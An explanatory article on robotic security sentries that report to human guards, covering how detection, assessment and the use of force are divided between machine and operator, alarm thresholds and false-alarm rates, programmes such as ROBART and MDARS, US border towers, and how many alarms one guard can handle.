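# Robotic sentries that report to human operators: dividing authority over detection and the use of force

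## What a robotic sentry does, step by step

A robotic sentry is an unmanned system that guards an area by sensing intruders and reporting them to a person. Some stay in one place, like the SGR-A1, an armed sentry that Samsung built for the border between the two Koreas. Others patrol on wheels. Some carry weapons, but a report-only sentry has no means of applying force, so it can only alert a person or speak to the intruder, usually through a loudspeaker.

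Engineers have worked on robotic sentries since the early 1980s, and throughout that time they have had to decide which parts of a guard's job the machine may do alone and which need a human decision. That requires dividing the job into separate tasks. A guard notices things, works out what they are, tells someone, judges the danger, chooses a response and occasionally uses force. A designer can give some of these tasks to a machine and leave the rest to people.

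### One intrusion in six steps

Suppose a wheeled robot patrols a fenced equipment depot at night while a single guard sits in a control room by the gate. At ten past two, a man carrying something long climbs the back fence and walks towards a storage shed.

The first step is detection, in which the robot's heat sensor picks up a moving warm source that wasn't there a moment ago, and the robot registers a possible intruder. The source could still be a fox. The second step is classification, in which software compares the source's size, shape and movement with stored patterns and labels it "person". The robot then alerts the control room, sending its position, the label and a live picture. It may also tell the man over a loudspeaker to stop.

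The guard now looks at her screen. Her task is assessment, which means judging what was detected and whether it is a threat. She cannot tell this from the label alone. Somebody is certainly there, but he may be a thief with a crowbar or a night-shift mechanic who has lost his gate pass and is bringing back a length of pipe. If he is the mechanic, this is a nuisance alarm, which is an alarm with a real but harmless cause.

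The step after assessment is deciding whether to ignore the man at the shed, speak to him through the robot, send a patrol, call the police, or use force. Engagement, the sixth step, is the use of lethal or non-lethal force against a target. A report-only sentry cannot take that step, so any force used on him would have to come from a guard or police officer who has gone there.

In real hardware the steps overlap. A sensor that responds only to moving body heat is already doing some classification when it detects something, and a program that scores how dangerous a detection looks has begun the assessment. The order of the steps matters more than the overlap, because a mistake in one step can affect the steps after it. If the software labels the mechanic's pipe a rifle, the guard starts her assessment expecting to see a rifle.

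### Four functions instead of one level

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automated systems, divided such a chain of steps into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. This division fits the sentry well, and a designer can automate each function to a different degree.

Detection belongs mostly to the first function. Classification and assessment are both part of the second function, analysis. The decision is the third function, and engagement is the fourth. The alert is harder to place because it carries the result of the machine's analysis to a person, but sending it is also an action that the machine must first select. A report-only sentry therefore performs all four functions on its own, on a small scale, each time it calls the control room, but it has no part in the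 decision about force.

Researchers used to rate a system's automation with a single number. Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. The scale became very influential, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

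A single score for autonomy can hide large differences between machines. The depot robot finds and labels intruders without help but has no weapon, so it scores high on the first two functions and has no engagement to automate. A remote-controlled gun on a tower scores near zero on the first three functions, because its operator searches the ground by eye through a camera, recognises the target, decides and presses a button. Motors then aim and fire the gun, doing all the physical work of the fourth function. An average across the functions could put both machines in the middle of the scale, although only the gun can hurt the man at the shed.

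The number also doesn't distinguish the steps a machine can take from those it is permitted to take. Fulsang (1985) managed the development of combat and security systems at Odetics, a Californian robot maker. In *Robots on the Battlefield*, he wrote that an unmanned anti-tank vehicle would need a threat sensor that could detect, classify and engage without human assistance. Yet he expected many years to pass before anyone permitted a robot to seek out and destroy an enemy entirely by itself. A machine may be capable of all six steps while its owner allows it only three, and inspecting the hardware alone will not reveal which three.

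### Human in, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the permission side describe a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing and acting. Suppose the depot robot now carries a weapon, nothing else has changed, and the guard is away from her desk when the alert arrives.

With a human in the loop, the robot cannot engage until a person approves that engagement. If nobody answers, the robot does not fire, and the man reaches the shed whether he is a thief or a mechanic.

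With a human on the loop, the robot can engage a target by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot fires.

With a human out of the loop, the machine engages without anyone being able to intervene in time. It does so whether or not the guard is present, and she learns what happened from the log.

All three terms concern engagement and leave open how much of the earlier work the machine does. In each version of the story, the robot detected and labelled the man by itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a computer that acts once a person approves is at level five, and one that gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts is at level six. If the person does nothing, only the level-six computer acts.

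Whether an operator is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on how much time she has to intervene. A guard with a stop button and two minutes to look at the picture is on the loop, but if she has only half a second, she is out of it in practice, even if the manufacturer describes her as on it.

### Two designs from the 1980s

Engineers in the United States built both kinds of robotic sentry, one that only reports and one that can shoot, within about two years of each other.

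The first was ROBART I, which Hobart R. Everett, a US Navy officer, built for his master's degree at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, to guard an ordinary house. *A Microprocessor Controlled Autonomous Sentry Robot* (Everett, 1982) describes a three-wheeled machine, a little under five feet tall without its antenna, with sensors for smoke, fire, toxic gas and flooding as well as for burglars. A filter on its microphones passed the sounds of a break-in, such as breaking glass or sawing, and suppressed the hum of a refrigerator. Three light sensors detected movement, and a passive infrared detector sensed body heat up to fifty feet away.

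Any of these sensors could give a false alarm. Headlights sweeping across a window could trip the light sensors, and thunder could trip the microphones. Everett therefore treated the first signal as a reason to check further. When the infrared detector fired during a patrol, the robot stopped and checked the spot with its other sensors. If they found nothing, it waited briefly and moved on. If they confirmed an intruder, it used a speech synthesiser to tell the person to leave, and it set off a siren if the person was still there after ten seconds.

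ROBART I thus handled detection, a rough classification based on agreement between sensors, and the alert. Everett (2005) recalls in *ROBART I*, a retrospective on the project, that the robot had no operator's console or radio link for alarms, so it spoke them aloud, and whoever woke up in the house had to assess the situation. He wrote that the robot ran preprogrammed responses to changing inputs and was oblivious to doing anything at all.

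In his thesis, Everett left open what should happen after the siren, writing that the right response "depends greatly on the application". He sketched one possibility that looks much like the depot. Several robots on different floors of a building, or in different parts of an industrial plant, would radio their position and status to a central station. The station could set off the building alarm and perhaps notify the police, and human guards or other robots would go to the scene to evaluate it.

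ROBART II, which Everett began in 1982, added a link to a human operator. By 1987 the Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego was using it as a test machine. *ROBART II* (Everett and Bianchini, 1987) describes a robot in radio contact with a desktop computer, whose software combined the readings of many different sensors into one threat score. The software declared an alarm when the score rose above a threshold, which varied with the time of day, the surrounding conditions and which sensors were active. The operator saw the score, the threshold and the state of each sensor laid over live video from the robot's camera.

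The sentry robot took over part of the assessment. *Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Sentry Robot* (Alderson, Priebe and colleagues, 1988) describes the aim as a high probability of detection together with the ability to tell actual alarms from nuisance alarms. The robot's score could not show whether someone had lost a gate pass, but the operator could use the video to check. *An automated security response robot* (Ciccimaro, Everett and colleagues) describes ROBART III, the first of these robots to carry a weapon. It had a compressed-air gun, strobe lights and sirens.

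PROWLER (Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response) was armed before it could identify intruders. Robot Defense Systems, a company in Thornton, Colorado, began developing it in 1983 as an outdoor sentry, a six-wheeled vehicle resembling a small tank. Rogers (1984) reported in the Newsweek article *Birth of the Killer Robots* that the company had just completed a prototype with two M60 machine guns and a grenade launcher. The final version was to add the computers, software and range-finding sensors it needed to patrol a perimeter and identify intruders.

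According to the article, buyers of the PROWLER would specify its sensors, its weapons and whether it needed permission from a remote monitoring station before opening fire. Walt Lee, the company's marketing coordinator, did not expect the PROWLER to carry lethal weapons in the United States, and said that if it did, "there will always be a human required in the loop". He added that some other countries did not have the same political or moral considerations.

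Robot sentries appealed partly because they could save money. Rogers put the price at perhaps $200,000 per robot, while a round-the-clock guard at a demanding military post could cost $300,000 a year. Bechtel National, a large construction company, had proposed the robots for an installation in the Middle East but had not yet installed one. Its security specialist, Don Davis, considered robot sentries inevitable, but he said the existing ones were crude, could at best follow limited instructions and could not necessarily be trusted with lethal weapons. His views support buying the robot for the first three steps and keeping the last three for people.

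Denning Mobile Robotics, a Massachusetts company, was building robots that would divide authority in this way. In the autumn of 1984 it planned to test a prison robot that would patrol the corridors at night, detect stray inmates, tell them to stay put and broadcast a warning to human guards. Benjamin Wellington, its head of marketing, doubted that the company would ever arm its robots. The military might accept that someone in the wrong place gets shot, he told Rogers, but "you can't get away with that if you're guarding Sears", the department store chain. He objected to the consequences of a mistake, and that objection would hold however good the sensors became.

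The Computer History Museum's *Sentry robot* entry describes Denning's 1985 report-only model, which could patrol for up to 14 hours at three miles an hour and radioed an alert about anything unusual within 150 feet. According to the entry, both the product and the firm failed. Robot Defense Systems, which made an armed sentry, also went out of business, so the companies' failures are poor evidence for either division of authority.

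This division is still in use, though neither company still exists. The table shows how the six steps are typically divided between machine and operator in the report-only design and in the two armed designs where a person can still prevent an engagement. A particular machine may do more or less of the analysis than the table shows.

| Step | Report-only | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
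| Detection | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classification | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Alert | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assessment | Person | Person, with the machine's label as a starting point | Machine; a person may check it |
| Decision | Person | Person approves each engagement | Machine, unless a person stops it |
| Engagement | Guards or police, if anyone | Machine, after approval | Machine |

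## How the machine detects an intruder and when it raises an alarm

The guard at the depot can assess only what the robot reports to her, and that depends largely on its sensors and the rule that turns their readings into an alarm.

### What each sensor contributes

The cheapest common sensor is the passive infrared detector, the kind that switches on porch lights. It senses heat from several wedges of space. When a warm body crosses from one wedge into the next, the heat reaching the detector changes and triggers it. The detector produces no picture and cannot distinguish a person from a large dog.

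A thermal camera also senses heat but forms an image of it, so it shows a person's outline and movement in complete darkness. A daylight camera needs light but shows colour and fine detail, such as a uniform or the object in someone's hand. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems*, a 2011 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats detection, classification and identification as separate tasks for a video image and lists the number of pixels each requires. An image can be sharp enough to show that somebody is at the depot's back fence but too coarse to show whether he is carrying a pipe or a rifle.

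Radar measures a target's distance by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. If the target is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo also returns at a slightly different frequency, which gives the target's speed. This Doppler shift equals 2 × the transmitted frequency × the target's speed ÷ the speed of light. For a 77-gigahertz radar, a person walking straight towards it at four feet per second shifts the echo by about 626 hertz. Radar also works through smoke, fog and dust.

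Ground sensors are buried along likely routes. Seismic sensors react to vibration and magnetic ones to passing metal. The US Border Patrol has used both since the early 1970s. *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, covers their performance in detail. A single alert showed only that something had moved nearby, but experienced staff could estimate a group's direction, speed and possible size from the order and timing of alerts along a string of sensors.

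### Combining the signals

Most sentries use more than one sensor, and the rule for combining their readings matters as much as the sensors do. Suppose two sensors each respond to 95% of intrusions and 10% of harmless movements, and their errors are independent. If the software raises an alarm only when both respond, it flags 1% of harmless movements (10% of 10%) but detects about 90% of intrusions (95% of 95%). If it raises an alarm when either responds, it detects 99.75% of intrusions but flags 19% of harmless movements.

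In practice, false alarms from different sensors are rarely independent. A deer is warm and moves, so it can trigger both a thermal camera and a radar, and the second sensor then filters out fewer false alarms than multiplying the two false-alarm rates would suggest. Combining sensors works best when different harmless things trigger each one. A hot exhaust vent may trigger the thermal camera and a swaying branch may trigger the radar, but the two are seldom in the same spot.

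Software can also blend the readings into one score, as ROBART II did in the 1980s. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) gives a recent formula. In this trackside system, a passive infrared detector and an ultrasonic sensor, which measures distance with sound, determine whether a camera switches on. An image classifier then examines the picture, and the software computes:

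intrusion score = λ × classifier's probability + (1 − λ) × sensors' probability

The score is λ times the classifier's probability plus (1 − λ) times the sensor probability, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that an engineer chooses. With λ at 0.7, a classifier probability of 0.9 and a sensor probability of 0.4 give a score of 0.75. The camera stays off until the first sensors respond, which saves power, but if they do not respond, the classifier has no picture to examine.

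### Sorting people from animals and vehicles

Some classifiers rely on how things move. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, described a ground radar called the Hornet that cancels out movement that goes in only two directions, such as trees bending in the wind or waves breaking on a shore. A person or vehicle entering the area adds a third component, which the radar cannot cancel and so registers as a target. The processor then uses the frequency of the echo to label the target a human, a vehicle or a helicopter. To build the category for people, the developers made as many as 400 radar passes of people walking and crawling in all directions.

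Newer systems mostly use neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled images. The network gives each detection a score for every category it has learned, perhaps 0.82 for "person" and 0.11 for "animal". It has no score for categories that its makers left out, which probably include one as specific as a mechanic who has lost his gate pass.

Designers can narrow the alerts further with rules about place, time and identity. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes an industrial safety robot that raises an intruder alert only when an unauthorised person is in a restricted zone outside permitted hours. To check authorisation, the software compares the person's appearance with a database of staff and accepts a match above a similarity of 0.7, a threshold set in a configuration file. Raising the threshold would make the robot mistake fewer strangers for staff but challenge more of the staff.

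### The alarm threshold

Every one of these systems ends with a score and a cut-off. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly to study radar operators, describes what happens when someone moves the cut-off. Each movement in the guarded area is either an intrusion or harmless, and the machine either raises an alarm or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes:

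| | Machine raises an alarm | Machine stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless movement | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of intrusions that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless movements that do. Security engineers often reserve "false alarm" for an alarm with no outside cause, such as one set off by electrical noise, and call an alarm set off by a fox a "nuisance alarm". Signal detection theory counts both as false alarms, as do the calculations below.

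Intrusions tend to score higher than harmless movements, but the two sets of scores overlap. A large dog, for example, can score higher than a man half hidden by a shed. Wherever the threshold sits in the overlap, some harmless movements will score above it and some intrusions below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better sensors or a better classifier can separate the two sets of scores and reduce both errors together.

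### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a robot guards a depot that has 10,000 harmless movements and 2 intrusions a month. If it detects 95% of intrusions and flags 1% of harmless movements, it will raise about 100 false alarms a month and about 2 real ones.

On average, the robot will detect 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 intrusions a month and raise 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 false alarms. Only 1.9% of its 101.9 alarms will be real, so the guard will check more than fifty false alarms, caused by foxes, branches and colleagues, for each real one. The robot will also miss 0.1 intrusions a month, or about one every ten months.

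The result follows from the mix of movements at the depot. Harmless movements outnumber intrusions by 5,000 to 1, so even if only a small fraction of them trigger alarms, those false alarms far outnumber the detected intrusions. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of cameras that look for drones, uses two measures that help show this problem. The false negative rate is misses divided by all real targets, which is 5% for the depot robot. The false discovery rate is false detections divided by all detections, which is 98% for the same robot. A seller who quotes "1% false alarms" is giving neither of these rates.

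If the robot flags 0.1% of harmless movements instead of 1%, false alarms fall from 100 to 10, and the share of alarms that are real rises to 1.9 out of 11.9, or 16%. Detecting every intrusion would help far less, because with the false-alarm rate still at 1%, only 2 alarms in 102 would be real.

Very low false-alarm rates are possible in some settings. *TaFall* (2026) reports a rate of 0.00126% for its own thermal sensor system, which detects people falling at home, and warns that even a 2% rate can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. Low rates are harder to achieve in a depot yard, where there are foxes, weather and delivery vans.

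Without a better robot, an owner can still cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% by raising the threshold, but this also lowers the hit rate. The table shows by how much, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a standard simplification in signal detection theory.

| Threshold | Intrusions detected | Harmless movements flagged | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between missed intrusions |
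|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 500 | 0.4% | 50 months |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 100 | 1.9% | 10 months |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | 10 | 14% | Under 3 months |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one spares the guard 90 false alarms a month and adds about 0.28 missed intrusions, or roughly 320 fewer false alarms for each additional missed intruder. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the shed contains and how long the guard takes to dismiss an alarm set off by a fox. The judgment would be very different if the robot could use force on the mechanic. Signal detection theory can be used to estimate the false alarms and missed intrusions at each setting, but a person still has to decide which balance is acceptable.

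### The radar on the MDARS patrol robot

The Mobile Detection Assessment and Response System (MDARS), a US Department of Defense programme, developed robots to patrol warehouses and storage yards. In *Radar-Based Intruder Detection for a Robotic Security System*, Cory, Everett and Pastore describe the sensors on the outdoor vehicle after tests in 1998. Under the written requirements, the robot had to detect at least 95% of intruders at sites in the two higher security classes and 90% in the two lower ones, at distances from 2 to 100 metres. It could raise no more than one nuisance or false alarm per shift.

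The vehicle stopped at random points on its patrol and turned a turret in steps, looking for movement with a thermal camera at each step. When the camera picked up movement, the software opened a track file recording the target's position, its shape in pixels and how long it persisted. The turret then centred on the most persistent target, and a radar pointing along the same line measured its distance and speed.

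A camera image alone does not show whether a target is small and near or large and far away. A fox two feet long at 50 feet spans the same width of the picture as a six-foot man lying down at 150 feet. Once the radar supplied the distance, the software could calculate the target's real size and compare it with a reference area of 32 square feet, which allows for a person with arms and legs fully extended. The radar divided the echoes into 30 distance bands, each 12.5 feet deep, looked for the strongest moving target in any of them, and reported it only if its echo exceeded the background by a threshold amount.

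Cory and colleagues put the detection rate above 99% and the false-alarm rate below 1%. They also report an almost-zero nuisance alarm rate in the first tests, which were run by the manufacturer, the Navy's systems centre and the Army's test centre at Aberdeen, Maryland. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the system, who do not give the number of trials or say what the 1% is a percentage of. To show with 95% confidence that a robot detects more than 99% of intrusions, testers would need to stage roughly 300 without a miss.

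The requirement is more informative than the result. It allows one false alarm a shift, or about 90 a month at three shifts a day. If the robot raised that many and detected 95% of the depot's two monthly intrusions, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

### Sensors and towers on the US-Mexico border

The Border Patrol's ground sensors provide a large count of what alarms turned out to be in ordinary use, which the MDARS tests do not. For its 2005 review, DHS OIG examined every alert from five 24-hour periods that April and May. In three southwestern sectors, the sensors produced 29,710 alerts, of which 252 led to an apprehension. Agents never established the cause of 62% of the alerts, because the dispatcher could not pass on the alert promptly, nobody was free to respond, or the agent arrived too late.

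Of the alerts that agents explained, 92% came from local traffic, trains, animals, equipment faults and other causes unrelated to illegal crossing. Only 2% ended in an apprehension, and another 6% involved people who turned back, got away or were waiting near the border. So about 8% of the explained alerts were real, a somewhat higher share than at the imaginary depot, but most were still false. The unexplained majority could have a different mix of causes.

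Camera sightings in the same sectors led to an apprehension 57% of the time, a much higher rate, but one that is hard to compare directly. The cameras could not detect movement. An operator had to be watching the right screen and opened a record only after seeing something suspicious, so a person had already excluded most of the harmless cases. The figure also omits crossings that took place on screens no one was watching. DHS OIG also cautions that the comparison can mislead.

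According to Construction Dive, citing US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, a newer type of autonomous surveillance tower scans with radar, turns its camera towards any movement and analyses the image to pick out items of interest such as people or vehicles. An agent then receives an alert and makes the final judgement on what the item is and whether it poses a threat. CBP deployed 46 such towers between 2019 and February 2020. DHS OIG's *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021) reports that their software distinguishes humans from other things and alerts agents "only to human activity".

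If the software does this reliably, it removes most of the 92% and spares agents some wasted trips. According to the same audit, agents from one California station routinely drove 45 minutes or more to investigate sensor alerts in places without video, and sometimes found that an animal or a gust of wind had caused them. But the auditors also found that CBP had no reliable process for measuring how well any of its surveillance technology worked.

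The records CBP did keep were poor. *Southwest Border Security* (2017), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that agents in the Rio Grande Valley had credited a type of fixed tower with helping in about 500 cases over seven months, although the sector had no such towers. The Border Patrol then issued new guidance and training, and GAO accepted that these fixed the problem. But in the 2021 audit, supervisors still said the data were too unreliable for judging the equipment.

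GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) counts 803 towers in the field and a plan for about 2,300 by March 2034, all with autonomous functions. The older towers had met all three of their key requirements, which cover detection, availability and data transmission, but testing for future deployments had not begun. The assessment gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the towers, so it doesn't show how many people they miss or how often cattle set off false alarms. Even so, Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports plans to add AI to 148 existing towers this year and to buy 50 new ones.

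HSToday summarised a statistical study that found strong evidence linking one type of fixed tower with fewer apprehensions, which the researchers read as a sign of deterrence. They may well be right, but apprehensions include only people who were found, so they cannot supply a miss rate. A miss rate should also include intruders missed because equipment failed. TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures* reports, citing a leaked memo obtained by NBC News, that about 150 of 500 tower cameras were out of service. Officials have since told GAO that availability has improved.

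### Why a good test score may not carry over

Recent tests of AI person detection show how much error rates depend on location. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) set alarm thresholds for a person detector on drone images from one location and then tested them at others. False detections were 1.7 to 3.4 times the target. A threshold meant to allow one false detection per frame allowed up to 3.08. If the depot robot's 1% rate rose by the same factors after delivery, the guard would get 170 to 340 false alarms a month instead of 100.

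The same study converts 0.64 false detections per frame into about 77 a minute for each drone, but one bush can produce a false detection in every frame. Software has to merge repeated detections of the same object into one event before anyone can tell how many alerts an operator would receive.

Test designers also choose the mix of events, which can make a detector look more reliable than it would be in service. The railway prototype faced 20 staged intrusions and 93 harmless triggers in one week. In the same test, the depot robot, which detects 95% of intruders and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events, would raise 19 true alarms and about one false one. Around 95% of its alarms would be real, compared with under 2% at the depot, even though the robot is the same. With only 20 intrusions, each miss also lowers the measured hit rate by five percentage points.

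The same caution applies to *SafeGuard ASF*, which reports that its robot detected 94.8% of intruders, almost exactly the depot robot's rate, and that 97.1% of its intruder detections were correct. The 97.1% would hold only at a site with a ratio of intruders to harmless people similar to the test's, and few sites have such a high proportion of intruders.

An overall hit rate can also hide poor performance in one category. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tuned two detectors to catch 95% of images containing fire or smoke. Both met the target overall because they did better on the easier images, but they caught only 91% to 92% of the images with smoke alone. That weakness matters in a fire alarm because faint smoke is often the earliest sign of fire. A buyer of a robotic sentry has the same reason to ask for separate hit rates by distance, weather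 and time of day.

### Who decides what the guard never sees

At the middle threshold, about 9,900 movements a month at the depot trigger no alert. Whoever set the threshold dismissed them in advance, perhaps months earlier and in another city. If one of them is the man with the crowbar, the effect is the same as if the guard had seen his picture and let him through, except that she had no chance to decide otherwise. This happens with report-only sentries as much as with armed ones, and keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent it, because these detections never reach a human.

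The MDARS requirement is unusual in stating the choice in writing. It allowed 90% detection at less sensitive sites, which meant that one intruder in ten might pass unnoticed there. That is defensible, since human guards miss people too, and other officials could read the figure and object to it. A technician who makes a ground sensor less sensitive after a week of alarms caused by cattle makes the same sort of choice, often without recording it as one.

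Categories work the same way. If a tower alerts agents only to human activity, they get no alert for anything the software labels an animal, so they can't check the label. Under the *SafeGuard ASF* rule, an authorised employee at a permitted hour triggers no intruder alert, regardless of what he is carrying out of the building. Both rules may be sensible, but they mean that the software does part of the assessment that the report-only design is supposed to leave to a person.

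Misses are also hard to find afterwards, because the alarm log records only hits and false alarms. Searching the discarded recordings would hardly help at the depot, where they contain about one intrusion in every 99,000 movements. Border Patrol officials described the same difficulty to DHS OIG in 2005. To measure the benefit of their equipment, they needed to know how many people had tried to cross and how many had succeeded, but they could not easily obtain either number. Staging intrusions is the practical way to find misses, provided the owner repeats the tests at the actual site and after each software change.

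Without such tests, the owner hears mostly about false alarms. The guard notices every false alarm and can complain that night, while a missed intruder may be discovered only when somebody counts the stock. An owner who adjusts the robot in response to complaints will tend to raise the alarm threshold, and the quieter nights that follow will look like an improvement even if the robot is missing more intruders.

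## How the alarm reaches a person and what one guard can handle

Once a robot raises an alarm, a guard has to notice it, find time for it and judge it correctly. Engineers on MDARS, the US Army and Navy's patrol-robot programme, built a host computer to manage alarms from many robots at once. They tested it with working guards, and later claimed that one person could use it to oversee up to 255 vehicles and sensors.

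### A host computer that handles the routine

Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues described the host in *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment* (1994), while they were testing it in a San Diego warehouse with two real robots and four simulated ones. They wanted a system that "basically runs itself" until something unusual requires a person. Saving on guards was a large part of the case for buying it.

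The host consists of several linked computers in the guard station. One of them, the Supervisor, tracks all the robots. When a robot is idle, the Supervisor assigns a second computer to plan a random route and radio it to the robot. The robot drives the route, stops at random points to look for intruders, and reports when it is idle again, and the Supervisor then orders another route. If a crate blocks the aisle, the planning computer uses the robot's recent sonar readings to work out a detour without the guard's help.

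A third computer regularly polls every robot for its position, battery charge and other details. Some replies count as exceptions, such as an intrusion alarm, a lost robot or a failed self-test. The Supervisor ranks the exceptions and sends the most urgent one to the next free Operator Station, a screen and set of controls for a single robot. The early version had one station for up to eight robots. Before an intrusion alarm reaches the guard, software on the robot has compared its sensor readings and confirmed the intruder. The Supervisor does not check that finding, so the guard is the first to review it.

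The guard gets live video from the robot's camera, which has already turned towards the disturbance. She can move the camera, send the robot somewhere else or drive it with a joystick. On later models, she can also talk to the person at the scene through a speaker and hear the reply. When she releases the robot, it goes back to its patrol.

By 2003 the engineers had added more ways to respond. In *Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces*, Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues describe a map on which the guard can click on each intruder and mark it "acknowledged", "rejected" or "authorized". She might choose "authorized" for a mechanic who has lost his gate pass. If she sends a patrol, its truck appears on the same map, and she can hand the robot over to the patrol, whose members steer it from a laptop or a handheld controller. The engineers compared this to air traffic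 controllers handing over an aircraft, since both parties keep monitoring the robot and must avoid giving it conflicting orders. A military policeman in one of the tests compared the robot to a police dog, which a team can post at a gate or send ahead into an unexplored area. Carroll and colleagues also foresaw arming the vehicles, but the robots that guards worked with could only report.

### Guards try it at Anniston Army Depot

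From March to October 1998, the Navy's engineers tested the indoor version with its intended users, the guards at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes the trial. One robot patrolled the central bay of a Second World War warehouse, with a second as backup, and the guards ran both from their post in another building. The guards had about two hours of training. Their supervisors had three hours, for material that the engineers thought needed about two weeks.

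The screen showed a floor plan of the warehouse, but during training the guards complained that they did not know exactly where on the depot the warehouse was. An engineer who had spent months in the building would hardly have noticed the problem, but a guard needs the location to send a patrol there. The engineers added the surrounding buildings and a north arrow.

Many of the other difficulties were exceptions unrelated to intruders. Cracks in the concrete floor jolted the robot's safety bumper, which triggered an emergency stop, and a guard had to press a button before the patrol could resume. The engineers filled the worst cracks and made the bumper less sensitive. After several months of reliable work, the rotating intruder sensor began to report intruders with high certainty in an empty warehouse. Dust from worn electrical contacts caused these false alarms, and the engineers fixed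 the problem with an insulating coating.

The guards also did things the software was not ready for. Twice, somebody halted a robot while it was charging, for unknown reasons, and it could not then resume patrol by itself. The engineers' long-term fix was to disable the halt button during charging. At other times, the schedule left both robots at their chargers and the warehouse without a patrol, because the software could not send out one robot early when the other ran low. The engineers redesigned the scheduling so that one script could coordinate both.

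The host software never crashed, and after the handover to the guards a robot got lost only three times. But some guards used the system more than others, and some refused to run it at all. Laird and colleagues do not explain why, nor do they report how many guards refused, how many alarms the guards assessed, or how long each assessment took. The trial used two real robots, and two simulated ones for demonstrations, so it could reveal a confusing map but could not show how many robots one guard can manage.

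The indoor robot never entered regular service. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Allegation Concerning the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System Program* (2006), it failed to meet requirements for docking, charging and obstacle detection in a 2001 Army user test. The Army suspended the indoor programme in 2003, when the company that made the robots closed, and later decided to end it, though the outdoor version continued.

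### The Nevada deployment

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, put the outdoor robot into service on 30 September 2010 at the Nevada National Security Site, a large government reserve in the desert. NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010) describes a vehicle that patrols remote areas at random, at up to 20 miles per hour, and needs direct action from an operator only when it encounters something to assess. The guards learned to start and postpone patrols, drive the robot by hand and talk to people through it. NNSA planned to add two more robots within six months.

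NNSA estimated that the robots would avoid $6 million of spending on cameras, towers, lights and buried cables, and a further $1 million a year on guards and equipment maintenance. The reasoning makes sense for a remote site, because a robot that carries its own camera makes it unnecessary to run a cable to every place worth watching. But NNSA published the figures four days after the first robot started work, so they are forecasts, and it did not compare them with the price of the robots. The Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology* repeats the estimates and corrects a website's claim that the robots were armed with missiles.

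Later users have been cautious too. Defense One's *Marines test unmanned vehicle for base perimeter defense* (2014) reports that the US Marines tested an MDARS vehicle at their base in Twentynine Palms, California, in January 2014. More recently, Caltrans, California's transport department, tried a commercial robot dog at an equipment yard and listed charging power, wireless signal, weather and maintenance as likely problems for future users. No intruders appeared during the Caltrans trial, so it revealed little about how an operator would respond to one.

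### Can one guard oversee 255 machines?

Carroll and colleagues claim at the start of their paper that the host lets a single guard oversee up to 255 unmanned vehicles or sensors. They later call 255 a theoretical number, raised from 32, and name computing power and radio bandwidth as the limits. They do not mention the guard's attention. Because 255 is the largest number that eight binary digits can hold, it may be just the highest address the software could assign.

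If each robot raises one alarm every two hours and a guard needs three minutes on average to assess each alarm, she can handle at most 40 robots. Together they would produce 20 alarms an hour, which would take up all her time.

She would be in trouble well before that, because alarms do not arrive at neat intervals. Two may come in the same minute, and one of them has to wait. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a single server, arrivals that are random and independent, and service times that vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the guard takes alarms in the order they arrive, the formula is:

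mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × mean assessment time

Here ρ is the share of the guard's time that alarms take up, which in this example is the number of robots divided by 40. At 20 robots ρ is 0.5, and the mean wait is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 3 = 3 minutes. At 36 robots ρ is 0.9, and the mean wait is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 × 3 = 27 minutes.

| Robots | Share of the guard's time | Mean wait before she looks | Alarms that wait over 5 minutes |
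|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 minute | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 30 | 75% | 9 minutes | 49% |
| 36 | 90% | 27 minutes | 76% |
| 38 | 95% | 57 minutes | 87% |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually all |

A man walking at four feet per second covers 720 feet in three minutes and more than a mile in 27. By the time the guard with 36 robots looks at the average alarm, he could have emptied the shed and left. A manager reading the guard's timesheet might still think the staffing about right, because the guard has six minutes an hour to spare.

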